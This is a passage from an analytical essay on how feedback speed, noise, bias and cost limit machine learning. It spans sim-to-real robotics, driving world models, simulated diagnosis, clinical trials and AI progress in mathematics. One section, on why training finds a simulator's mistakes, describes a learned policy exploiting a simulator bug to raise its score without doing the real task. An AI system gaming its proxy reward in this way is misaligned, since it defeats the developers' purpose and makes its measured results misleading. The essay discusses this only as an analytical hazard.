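where $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon. Errors about the next state count with the square of the horizon because the horizon matters twice. A longer episode gives the model more chances to go wrong, and each mistake can affect the reward in all the steps that remain. Errors in the reward don't spread in this way, so, as *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes, they are less serious.

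Lobel and Parr replaced this bound with the smallest one possible:

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}$$

The table compares the two for a model with perfect rewards that misplaces a thousandth of the probability at each step.

| Effective horizon | Largest possible return | Original bound | Tight bound | Tight bound as a share of the largest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
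| 10 steps | 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.9% |
| 100 steps | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 9% |
| 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 999 | 500 | 50% |
| 10,000 steps | 10,000 | 99,990 | 9,091 | 91% |

A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in less than two minutes. In the last row, the original bound is ten times the largest error that could occur. Its proof adds newly misplaced probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the real and modelled futures still overlap. In this example, the overlap is at least 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

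A two-state example shows that no smaller bound is possible. In reality, the learner stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step. In the model, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of moving permanently to a state with no reward. In most tasks, a small error in the model does less harm. A walking robot that slips a little further than the model predicted can correct itself with the next step, which is probably one reason walking policies transfer well despite their many steps.

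*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes from Lobel and Parr's result that better mathematics won't shrink the gap between simulation and reality, and that any improvement must therefore come from how engineers train the simulator.

Another option is to predict a plan's final reward directly, without simulating the intermediate steps. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers an AI agent that has to choose among several plans, each with a final reward between 0 and 1. If a simulator makes an error of at most 0.01 per step, its estimate after 50 steps may be off by as much as 0.5, plus any error in judging the final state. A model that predicts the reward directly makes only one error per plan. If that error is at most 0.1, the plan the agent picks is at most 0.2 worse than the best one. However, such a model needs records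 of how similar plans turned out, and the rewards of long tasks may be harder to predict directly.

### Why training finds the simulator's mistakes

The lemma concerns a fixed policy. Lobel and Parr show that a learner that looks for the best policy in a simulator can lose up to twice as much, because the simulator may underestimate the best policy and overestimate the one the learner picks. Suppose the true values of policies A and B are 60 and 50, and the simulator's estimates can be off by up to 6. If the estimates are 54 for A and 56 for B, the learner chooses B and loses 10.

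As with any biased proxy, picking the highest-scoring policy favours policies that the simulator overrates, and further training can exploit the error. In a simulator where a foot that sinks slightly into the floor comes out with extra speed, a clumsy random gait would occasionally benefit by accident. Reinforcement learning would make the lucky movements more frequent until the robot crossed the room by vibrating its feet, which would not move it forward on a real floor.

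A simulator learned from recordings has a different form of the same weakness. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the lemma, in which error comes from the model's mistakes on the kind of data it learned from and from the distance between the new policy and the one that collected the data. Training increases that distance. Engineers can run the new policy in the real world, add the recordings to the model's data and train again, but each correction takes a round of real trials.

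### Measuring the real system, or varying the simulated one

In system identification, engineers fit the simulator to the machine. They send the robot a series of commands, record how it moves, run the same commands in the simulator, and adjust masses, friction and motor delays until the two movements match. This requires the right equations and informative recordings. A robot that pushes a block across a table at constant speed measures only the friction force, which is the same for a 1 kg block with a friction coefficient of 0.4 and a 2 kg block with a coefficient of 0.2. The simulator may fit every such push and still be wrong by a factor of two about the force needed to lift the block. If the equations leave something out, such as slack in a gear, the fitting procedure compensates with a wrong value for some other parameter, which masks the omission.

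Domain randomisation avoids the need for exact values. The program draws new values for friction, mass, delay, lighting and so on for each episode, and the learner looks for the policy with the best average return:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\left[J(\pi, \xi)\right]$$

Here $\xi$ is one set of values, $p(\xi)$ is the range the engineers chose, and $J$ is the return. The engineers hope that reality will look like one more variation. A policy with a memory can do better than a compromise, because it can work out during an episode how slippery the block is and adapt.

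Engineers who randomise a simulator's parameters have to guess the ranges. If the range of friction is too narrow, it may not include the friction of the real floor. If it is too wide, the robot learns to walk cautiously enough for ice and does so even on dry carpet. Engineers also can't randomise an effect that the simulator doesn't model.

Randomising the simulation helped OpenAI's robot hand work in reality, but required much more training. In simulation, the policy typically reached the test's maximum of 50 successful turns in a row. On the real hand, the median was 13 with all the randomisations and zero without any. Learning the task took about three years of simulated experience without randomisation and about 100 years with it. In 2019 OpenAI used a version of the method that automatically widened the ranges of randomisation as the policy improved. The hand solved a Rubik's cube in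 60% of attempts from scrambles that took 15 turns to undo, but only 20% from the hardest ones.

Varying the objects also helps. *SimFoundry* (2026), which generates simulated scenes automatically, added "cousins" of each object, similar but not identical to it. Policies trained with the cousins did better on real robots, both with the original objects and with new ones.

### Adding real data

A policy trained in a simulator can finish its training in the real world, which works well if simulated practice has already taught it to succeed some of the time. If that practice raises a robot's success rate from 1% to 60%, each real-world pass or fail then provides about twelve times as much information. The robot still needs a way to measure success and to reset after each attempt, and with only a few recordings it may adapt to conditions specific to one table or one afternoon.

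Engineers can also use the real data to correct the simulator. *ASAP*, a 2025 project on agile movements for humanoid robots, first trained policies in simulation and recorded a real robot carrying them out. A neural network then learned what adjustment to each action would make the simulated robot move as the real one had. The researchers retrained the policies in the corrected simulator and ran them on the real robot again. The real data was hard to collect. Two robots were damaged during the recordings, which yielded only enough data to correct the ankle joints.

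When nobody can write down the equations, a neural network can learn the whole simulator from recordings. This kind of simulator, called a world model, predicts the next observation, often a video frame, from the current one and an action. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a robot policy receives a generated frame and selects an action, the world model generates the next frame, and the cycle repeats. Since each prediction becomes part of the next input, small errors can build up, as in the simulation lemma. World models also need a lot of data, including recordings of failures. A model trained only on recordings of careful drivers has little basis for predicting what happens when a car takes a bend too fast, and may generate a convincing video of the car staying on the road.

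### Walking and driving

Legged robots now learn very quickly in simulation. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) trained humanoid walking policies in 15 minutes on one graphics card, using randomised physics, rough ground and random pushes. The policies then worked on real robots. Walking depends mostly on the feet, the ground and gravity, and the simulator models all three.

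Human behaviour is much harder to simulate than terrain. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), researchers at Apple trained a driving policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated traffic in which all the other drivers were copies of the same policy. It averaged more than 17 years of continuous driving between incidents in simulation. This figure is exact and easy to check, but it doesn't measure how often the policy would crash in a real city.

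Waymo's simulator is a world model. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, it builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model with broad knowledge of how the world looks, and was trained further to produce readings from lidar, the laser sensor on Waymo's cars. It can therefore generate scenes the cars have rarely encountered, such as a flooded street, a tornado or an elephant on the road.

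Engineers can control the simulated car's actions, the layout of the scene and, through written instructions, other features. Waymo (2026) gives the example of a drive in which the car yielded. The simulator can replay the scene with the car driving more assertively to test whether going ahead would have been safe. Credit assignment needs this kind of counterfactual, which driving on real roads can't provide. Older methods rebuild the scene from the recording, and their images break down when the new route strays too far from the original, because the cameras didn't record what was there. A learned model can fill in the missing parts.

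The simulator predicts what the recordings leave out, and those predictions are hardest to check where a check would be most useful. Waymo can compare thousands of simulated lane changes with real ones, but it has almost no recordings of elephants. The simulator also has to predict how another driver would have reacted if the Waymo car had driven more boldly, which the original recording doesn't show. The test of the whole system is still its crash record on real roads.

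### How well simulated scores predict real ones

Robot researchers also use simulators to compare finished policies, since testing every version on a real robot is slow. The scores can all be too low for this purpose, as long as the order is right. In *DREAM* (2026), which reconstructs a real scene in simulation, success rates were mostly 7 to 14 percentage points below those on the robot, but the comparison between policies held. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), scores were slightly too high but correlated strongly with real results on all four tasks.

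The correlations can be high. *SimFoundry* reports an average of 0.911, and *WorldComposer* (2026) reports 0.91 over three tasks. But the correlation depends heavily on the simulator. With the same policies and procedure, the average for PolaRiS, an earlier system, was more than 0.59 lower than SimFoundry's.

Simulation results can correlate highly with real ones and still put the wrong policy first. Suppose three policies succeed 80%, 70% and 30% of the time in reality, and 50%, 60% and 10% in simulation. The correlation is 0.93, but the second-best policy scores highest in simulation. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) notes that correlation is also unstable when the policies are about equally good, and describes another measure, mean maximum rank violation. A policy's violation is the largest real difference in success rate between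 it and any policy that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it, and the measure is the average violation over all policies. In the example, the top two policies each have a violation of 0.10 and the third has none, so the average is 0.067. SimFoundry's was 0.018, which means its ranking mistakes involved policies of nearly equal quality.

Real tests are noisy too, which limits how well any simulator's results can correlate with them. With 20 trials, a success rate of 50% has a standard error of 11 points. If the policies' true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points, even a perfect simulator would have an expected correlation of only about 0.88 with the measured rates. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) ran 16 to 27 real trials for each version of a policy, and cites this as one reason for the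 mismatches between its simulated and real results, along with errors in appearance and physics. The general trends still agreed. For example, one policy for packing a soft toy performed best after 5,000 training steps and much worse by 7,000, both in the simulator and on the robot, so the researchers could have used the simulator to choose which version to keep.

A few real trials can also correct a simulator's average score. Suppose a policy succeeds in 62% of 1,000 simulated scenes. Researchers recreate 50 of those scenes in the real world, where the policy's success rate is 8 percentage points higher than in the matching simulations. Adding this difference gives a corrected estimate of 70%. The correction removes the simulator's bias but leaves the noise from the 50 comparisons. If real and simulated results have the same variance, the corrected estimate is more precise than one from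 the 50 real trials alone only when the correlation between the paired results is above 0.5.

This correlation is between single trials, and it can be low even when policies' average scores in simulation and reality correlate well. For example, a real gripper may narrowly miss a cup that the simulated one catches. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) therefore ran each simulated trial from 20 starting points in a two-centimetre square around the real starting point, averaged the results, and used the same random seed in simulation and reality.

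The savings can be large. *RoboWorld* reproduced a real-world ranking of eight policies in 100 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, with a language model scoring the results. At an assumed $3 an hour, this cost less than $40 per policy. But validating a simulator is expensive because it requires the real-world testing that the simulator is meant to avoid. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) turns videos of robots into simulated scenes, and a full check would mean physically rebuilding those rooms with the same textures and camera positions. The paper did this for only one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded in both simulation and reality and a third failed in both, which is encouraging but very little evidence.

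Several of these tests also used policies trained to imitate demonstrations, so the policies had no chance to learn to exploit the simulator that scored them. The correlation of 0.91 for such policies may not hold for a policy trained for a million episodes to raise its score in that same simulator.

### How well people know the underlying process

The table orders some domains roughly by how far people can write down the rules.

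| Process | What is known | What a simulator tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Board games | The complete rules | Nothing |
| Digital chips | The logic exactly, the timing closely | Cases that nobody thought to simulate |
| Rigid bodies | The laws of motion | Friction, impacts and wear |
| Cloth, rope and soft toys | The laws, but not the properties of each object | How a particular object bends and sticks |
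| Human bodies | Many separate mechanisms | How they interact, and how people differ |
| Markets | Past prices | How other traders respond to a new strategy |

Chip designers depend on simulation because a correction after manufacture takes months and can cost millions of dollars. Their models are excellent, but in a 2024 industry survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens, only 14% of projects got a chip right on the first attempt. A chip has too many possible states to simulate them all, so testing is incomplete even when the simulator is accurate.

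Using a trading strategy changes the market. A trading program can replay ten years of prices and find a strategy that would have made a fortune, but the replay leaves out the effect of the program's own orders on those prices. A large buyer pushes the price up, and competitors who notice a profitable pattern trade on it until it disappears. More historical data wouldn't remove this error, because the data come from a market in which nobody was using the strategy.

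### Cells and patients

Biologists know many parts of a cell but not all the ways they affect one another. In 2022 a team led from the University of Illinois simulated a full cell cycle of a bacterium that scientists had cut down to 493 genes. A human cell has about 20,000 protein-coding genes and regulates them in far more ways than the bacterium does.

Neural networks offer a shortcut to simulating cells by learning from experiments in which researchers switch genes on or off. In 2025 Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders compared seven such models with very simple methods, such as adding the separate effects of changing two genes to predict their combined effect. None of the models predicted the results better than the simple methods did. Newer models may do better, but the comparison is a reason not to judge a simulated cell by the size of its network.

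Simulated patients already work for some narrow purposes. In 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes, with 300 virtual patients, in place of animal tests for programs that control insulin pumps. The simulator mainly has to predict blood sugar, which doctors can measure every few minutes. The programs still had to go through trials in people. Educating Silicon predicts something similar for biology generally: a very good simulation probably wouldn't replace clinical trials, but it might greatly reduce how many of them fail. Drug companies would then run fewer failing trials, but each trial would take as long as before.

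### Microsoft's simulated diagnoses

Microsoft's study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026, used another kind of simulated patient. An earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes the simulation, which uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A doctor or an AI system sees two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. Another language model grades the diagnosis, and a program adds up the price of the visits and tests.

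MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading theory and one who watches the cost. In one case, a hospital patient who was withdrawing from alcohol had drunk hand sanitiser. A standard model suspected an antibiotic, ordered brain scans and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser, the patient admitted drinking it, and the panel confirmed the diagnosis for $795.

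The table gives the 2026 results from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard journal cases | 83% | 36% with reference works, 22% without |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

With 304 cases, the standard error of the 83% is about two points, so luck can't explain the lead. The study is good evidence that the system can choose questions and tests, then use the answers to reason its way to the diagnosis in the file. The study also met two objections to the 2025 version, in which the doctors couldn't look anything up and all the cases were unusually hard. Reference works raised the doctors' score by 14 points, which shows how much such a comparison depends on working conditions. The study didn't include the specialist teams who would normally handle many of these cases.

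The simulated patient also differs from a real one, who may deny having drunk the hand sanitiser and whose test results can mislead. When someone orders a test that the original doctors never ran, the Gatekeeper invents a result that fits the rest of the case. Nori and colleagues introduced this because participants could tell from an answer of "not available" that they were on the wrong track. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses found problems in only eight, and none gave away the diagnosis. But reviewers cannot establish what a test would have shown if nobody ran it, and the Gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it invents the result.

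Every patient in the 2025 version had a serious illness, so Nori and colleagues couldn't measure how often the system would wrongly diagnose a healthy person. Suppose 10 of 1,000 people have a dangerous condition, and a system detects nine of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Doctors would then have to investigate about 50 healthy people along with the nine sick ones, and some follow-up tests carry risks.

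The scores also measure only diagnosis, not whether patients would get better treatment or live longer. Microsoft plans to test the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. EconoTimes reports that patients there will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently. No start date is public. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) adds that the trial will take place in emergency waiting rooms, where the task is triage, or deciding who needs a doctor first.

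## How the four properties combine to set the number of learning rounds

Larger samples, proxies and simulators each improve some part of a learner's feedback, but few learners have the resources to improve everything. A short calculation shows which improvement would help a particular learner most. It treats learning as a series of tests in which the learner changes a policy, compares the new version with the old one and keeps the better one.

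### A simple model

Suppose the learner has time $T$. Each round takes the latency $L$ plus the time $P$ to prepare the next trial, so the number of rounds is

$$R = \frac{T}{L + P}$$

Preparation includes analysing the results, deciding what to change, getting approval and building whatever the next trial needs. Huang and colleagues point out that a new robot policy usually requires work on the hardware, which can take more labour than collecting the data.

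The learner can run at most $C$ trials at once, and it has to spread a budget $B$ over all its rounds at a price of $c$ per trial. The number of trials in a round is therefore

$$n = \min\left(C,\ \frac{B}{cR}\right)$$

Half of these trials test the old version and half test the new one. By the sample-size rule, the smallest improvement that one round can reliably detect is about

$$\delta = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{n/2}}$$

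Bias puts a lower limit on this figure. If the check can score a change up to $b$ too high for reasons unrelated to the goal, a measured gain smaller than $b$ may not be real, however many trials the learner runs.

Let $g$ be the size of a gain worth finding. Detecting it takes $N = 32\sigma^2/g^2$ trials. If a round has fewer trials than that, the learner has to merge several rounds into one larger round. The number of useful rounds, each big enough to detect $g$, is

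$$U = \min\left(R,\ \frac{RC}{N},\ \frac{B}{cN}\right)$$

rounded down, or zero if $b$ is at least as large as $g$. The three terms are the limits set by time, by the number of trials that can run at once, and by money.

The model is only an illustration. It assumes that results are independent, that preparation starts after the previous results arrive, and that prices, noise and bias stay constant throughout. It counts chances to test a change, not successful changes, and a learner with thousands of useful rounds may still run out of good ideas.

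### Five cases over five years

The first table gives the inputs for five learners with five years each. A dagger marks a figure that comes from a source or follows from one, and the rest are guesses. "Points" means percentage points, except for the stories, which readers score out of ten.

| Input | Code with unit tests | Short stories | Advertising | Late-stage drug trial | New collider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
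| Latency | 10 seconds | 1 day | 14 days† | 2.88 years† | 3 years† |
| Preparation | 1 hour | 1 day | 14 days | 1 year | 12 years† |
| Trials at once | 100,000 attempts | 10,000 readings | 2 million people† | 921 patients† | 1 machine |
| Price per trial | 1 cent | $5 | 7 cents† | $40,000† | 15 billion francs† |
| Budget | $1 million | $1 million | $10 million | $100 million | 4 billion francs† |
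| Noise ($\sigma$) | 50 points | 2 points | $75† | 50 points | Negligible |
| Gain worth finding ($g$) | 2 points | 0.2 points | 2.8 cents† | 10 points | A new particle |
| Bias ($b$) | 1 point | 0.5 points | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero |

The advertising figures describe the typical retail campaign in Lewis and Rao. The campaign costs 14 cents for each person who sees the advertisements, or 7 cents per participant, since the control group sees none. The gain of 2.8 cents in sales per person is the difference between a 10% return and breaking even.

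The figures for the drug trial come from *Inclusion of phase III clinical trial costs in health economic evaluations* (Gandjour, 2024), which reviews published estimates. The cost estimates range from about $17,500 to $62,000 per patient, and it is unclear from the source of the 2.88 years whether that is the length of the whole trial or of one patient's part in it.

The collider is the Future Circular Collider, a proposed 91-kilometre ring that CERN would build under the Swiss-French border. CERN's *Feasibility Study for the Future Circular Collider is now finalized* puts the cost of the first stage at 15 billion Swiss francs over 12 years. Fabiola Gianotti, who led CERN at the time of the study, told Scientific American that its existing budget could cover 65% of that, which comes to about 4 billion francs in five years. The three-year latency is the time from the Large Hadron Collider's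 start in 2009 to the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. One trial is one machine with all its data, not a single collision.

| Result | Code | Stories | Advertising | Drug trial | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds that time allows | 43,700 | 913 | 65 | 1 | 0 |
| Trials per round | 2,290 | 219 | 2 million | 921 | – |
| Smallest gain detectable despite noise | 5.9 points | 0.76 points | 30 cents | 9.3 points | – |
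| Useful rounds | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The advertiser can learn from a single campaign whether an advertisement has any effect, but five years of campaigns won't be enough to tell whether it earns 10% or breaks even.

### Improving one property at a time

The next table shows the number of useful rounds after a tenfold improvement in one property, with everything else unchanged.

| Tenfold improvement in | Code | Stories | Advertising | Drug trial | Collider |
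|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Latency | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Noise (standard deviation) | 43,700 | 0 | 56 | 1 | 0 |
| Bias (verifiability) | 5,000 | 62 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Price | 43,700 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Every property makes a difference somewhere, and faster feedback helps in only one of the five cases.

Code has the fastest feedback, so money limits the number of rounds long before time does. The learner could start a new round every hour but can pay for only 5,000 rounds large enough to give a reliable comparison. Cheaper attempts or less noise would allow more rounds, because either reduces the cost of a reliable comparison. The unit tests hardly vary, so the noise comes from the program, which solves about half its problems. Running both versions on the same problems would remove some of this noise. With a budget of $10 million, preparation would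 limit the number of rounds instead.

The limit also changes as the program improves. A program that solves half its problems can gain 2 points at most 25 times. Once the remaining gains are smaller than the tests' bias of 1 point, further rounds are not useful until someone writes better tests.

For the stories, the other three improvements don't help until the bias shrinks. Once it does, the budget limits the learner to 62 rounds, although there is time for 913. The bias of 0.5 points is the least certain number in the table, because measuring it would require an agreed test of a good story, and no such test exists.

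In advertising, reducing noise is the only single change that helps. Cutting the standard deviation tenfold cuts the number of trials needed a hundredfold, so the comparison somewhat favours noise reduction. But even a tenfold cut in the variance would give the advertiser five useful rounds, while a tenfold cut in price or latency would give none. Reaching ten times as many people at a tenth of the price would also give five, but a company may not have that many potential customers.

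Latency limits the number of rounds in the drug trial at every price in Gandjour's range. One round in five years may be optimistic. *Characteristics of interventional clinical trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov, 2018–2023* reports that 60.9% of industry-funded trials of all kinds that began in 2018 had finished within five years. In the same data, the median industry-funded phase 3 trial had 358 patients, enough to detect a difference of about 15 percentage points but not 10.

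No single improvement would be enough for the collider to complete a learning round. Even with instant results, building the machine would take 12 years. If construction were ten times as fast, the budget would still cover only about a quarter of the price. Over 15 years, there would be time for one round, and CERN's existing budget would cover the machine if its price were about a third lower.

Price and preparation time are linked in this case, because CERN would spread the cost over many annual budgets, and a cheaper machine might also be finished sooner. Upgrades are slow too. The Large Hadron Collider closed in June 2026 for four years of work (Digital Journal, 2026, *World's largest particle smasher halts for upgrade*), so a single preparation step takes up most of a five-year period. Preparation can also be wasted. The US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993,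 after construction in Texas had begun (Canelli, 2026, *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*).

### How the properties affect one another

In the model, testing one drug takes 800 patients and costs $32 million. Testing ten drugs one after another would take about 39 years. Testing them in parallel would take less than four, but the company would have to find the $320 million much sooner and choose all ten drugs before seeing any results.

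That restriction matters little when the learner only has to pick from a fixed list, but much more when each step of a task depends on getting the previous one right, as in the earlier corridor example.

Faster feedback can make each round less precise if the budget stays the same. In the advertising case, cutting the latency tenfold raises the number of rounds from 65 to 118, but the company can afford only 1.2 million people per round. The smallest effect it can detect in one round rises from 30 to 39 cents. To benefit from the extra speed, it would need a larger budget or larger effects to look for.

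A larger budget reduces noise but not bias. If the budget for the stories rose from $1 million to $100 million, noise would hide only gains below about 0.11 points. The learner could then measure a gain of 0.2 points accurately but still not know whether the stories had improved or just suited the readers' shared biases better.

Noise does more damage when latency is high, because repeating a doubtful test takes longer. Repeating the comparison takes about an hour for the code and nearly four years for the drug. Trials for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) are slow, and they are noisy because the disease's course varies greatly between patients. *From Signal to Certainty* (Cazzola, Stolz and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a trial needs about 1,000 patients per group, followed for three years, to detect a halving of the decline in lung function.

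Two large trials of the drug itepekimab ran in parallel. The drug reduced disease flare-ups by 27% in one trial but had no significant effect in the other. By running both at once, the developers found the disagreement without waiting years for a second trial, but resolving it with another trial would mean another long wait. Regulators face the same choice between speed and certainty. The share of US drug approvals supported by at least two main trials fell from 81% in 1995–1997 to 53% in 2015–2017, and the US Food and Drug Administration now proposes to make one trial the default.

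Delay and noise together may reduce human learners' performance by less than the sum of their separate effects. *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* describes an experiment in which 249 people ran a simulated service company, setting pay and the structure of work for 24 simulated quarters at a time. The most profitable strategy was to invest in skilled staff, which lowered profits at first. The experimenters randomly assigned people short or long delays, with or without noise. The table shows how far performance fell, in the paper's units, compared with short delays and no noise.

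| Condition | Fall in performance |
|---|---|
| Noise only | 1,603 |
| Long delays only | 3,448 |
| Long delays and noise | 3,678 |

If the two effects were additive, the last figure would be 5,051. Perhaps people with long delays had learned so little that noise could do little further harm. The evidence that the effects overlap is weak, however, because the interaction was significant only at the 10% level. The experiment also gave everyone the same number of decisions, so it did not test the main effect of latency in the model, which is that slow feedback allows fewer rounds.

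Slow feedback may also lead people to learn the wrong thing. In two experiments, Rahmandad and Gary (2023), *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies*, found that longer delays pushed both ordinary participants and experienced managers towards strategies with quick returns, even when slower ones were better. Delay and uncertainty could also make people stick with the strategy they first believed in. Managers were more confident in their beliefs, and did worse than ordinary participants when those beliefs didn't fit the task. In the model, a learner without enough evidence makes no progress, but the learners in these experiments could end up with a worse strategy than the one they might have found.

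Long tasks often make several properties worse at once. A software agent's long episode takes more time than a short answer and costs about $1.30 instead of 1 cent, yet each may receive only one pass-or-fail result. At that price, the budget for code would pay for 38 useful rounds instead of 5,000. If each part of the task depends on the part before it, the learner also needs more rounds.

### Is one scale from fast to slow enough?

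One objection is that the properties go together so often that a single scale is good enough. Drug development offers some support. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) compared the research spending of 268 drug companies with their patient-months, the number of patients in trials multiplied by the months each took part. Spending rose by 0.92% for every 1% increase in patient-months, at an average of $6,475 per additional patient-month. Following the same patients for longer should therefore cost more as well as take more time. However, the study compared companies, not individual trials, so some of this pattern may only reflect large companies testing more patients.

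The scale works best when task length causes the other problems. Among agent tasks of the same kind, longer ones tend to have slower, sparser and more expensive feedback, so an engineer can infer most of what matters from the length. Among drug trials that measure the same outcome, longer ones usually cost more too. The scale also correctly separates extreme cases, such as unit-tested code and a new collider.

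Latency alone does not predict the number of useful rounds for the stories and the advertising. From shortest latency to longest, the five cases are code (5,000 useful rounds), stories (0), advertising (0), the drug trial (1) and the collider (0). The drug trial takes 75 times as long as an advertising campaign to give a result, but only the trial can detect the gain it is designed to measure. Readers return verdicts on the stories within a day at $5 each, and faster or cheaper readers would still give the learner no useful rounds.

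These results depend on the guesses in the first table, and a larger budget or a bigger effect could change which property limits the number of rounds. A lucky advertiser might find a campaign that raises sales by $1 per person, which one round would easily detect. But the scale couldn't predict that change either, because the campaign would still take 14 days.

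## How well these properties predict where AI has advanced

If feedback sets the number of useful rounds, AI should have advanced furthest where trials are quick, cheap and easy to check. Two forecasts from 2025 let us test this without relying entirely on hindsight. Wei's list of properties implied that AI would first master tasks with fast, objective checks. Narayanan and fellow computer scientist Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that the outside world limits how fast AI can progress in work where mistakes have serious consequences.

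### The speed-limit argument

Narayanan and Kapoor separate AI methods, such as language models, from applications, such as a product that handles insurance claims. They accept that methods can improve suddenly, but argue that applications improve through a loop in which developers run a system under realistic conditions, collect data on how it did, and produce a version that can handle harder conditions. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, went through this loop in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much developers could increase the scale from one round to the next.

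Other obstacles apply even where nobody's life is at risk. Much of what an organisation knows is tacit, or unwritten, so an AI system can't learn it by reading. Companies are also reluctant to share private data, so a system may have to learn separately in each hospital or law firm, and developers can't pool the trials. New knowledge about drugs or economic policy requires experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies should not let such experiments grow quickly for the sake of AI. In slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan says that learning from the internet is over and AI now needs to learn by doing.

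Most of this argument concerns cost, including harm, and the number of trials a learner can run at once, but one of its examples is about verifiability. The health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions in the tests relied partly on diagnoses doctors had already made. More tests of the same kind would have given the same misleading result.

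### Cotra's reply

Cotra suggests that skills learned in games, code and simulations might carry over to costly real tasks. In her illustrative example, an AI model that has done ten million practice runs on video games might need only 10,000 real examples to learn a lawyer's work, instead of ten million. In the model of the previous section, the learner would need a thousandth as many trials, though the feedback on each would be as slow and expensive as before.

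She suspects that AI agents were unreliable because they lacked the general abilities to notice their own errors and to learn from little data. If so, developers might not have to fix failures one by one in every field.

Narayanan told Cotra that the most convincing experiment against his view would be to develop a real-world skill purely or mostly in a laboratory. His examples were driving, planning a wedding, and drafting an effective legal complaint by talking to the client. An agent that could shop reliably would also persuade him, even if it were too slow and expensive to sell. A general assistant would too, if it appeared in 2025 or 2026 and could send emails and book flights well enough for him to want to use it.

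There is now some evidence that AI has one of the abilities Cotra described as missing. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. Ten trials is very few for reinforcement learning. But a board game has fixed rules and mistakes in it are harmless, so the result is little evidence of how well AI would learn in a law firm.

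### Mathematics and software

The most dramatic progress of 2026 came in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the help of internal Claude models.

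An earlier release by OpenAI shows how favourable the feedback is in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. It estimates very roughly that each result used $100 to $1,000 of computing. If the failures cost the same, the total was between $400,000 and $4 million. The more than 3,600 failures harmed nobody, so a 9% success rate was acceptable in a way it would not be in a hospital.

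A scale of feedback speed would probably have put research mathematics near the slow end. People had worked on some of its problems for decades, and refereeing a long proof can take more than a year. A formal proof removes most of that refereeing delay because a computer can check it. One of OpenAI's results rules out some of the places where the Riemann hypothesis could have failed. Its proof is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is nine lines and uses a standard definition, so a mathematician can easily see what the computer has certified.

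Only 42% of the 372 results came with a complete certificate from the proof checker Lean. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs by 10 October and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues call normal at the frontier of mathematics. The company published its prompts for only ten proofs, so outsiders can't tell how much automatic checking helped find the rest. The record is what we would expect if verifiability matters, but also if the model had become good at mathematical reasoning in general.

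AI has also succeeded at large software rewrites. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes moving about 535,000 lines of code to a new programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that GitHub rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of code in about three and a half months, with an AI bill of roughly $120,000.

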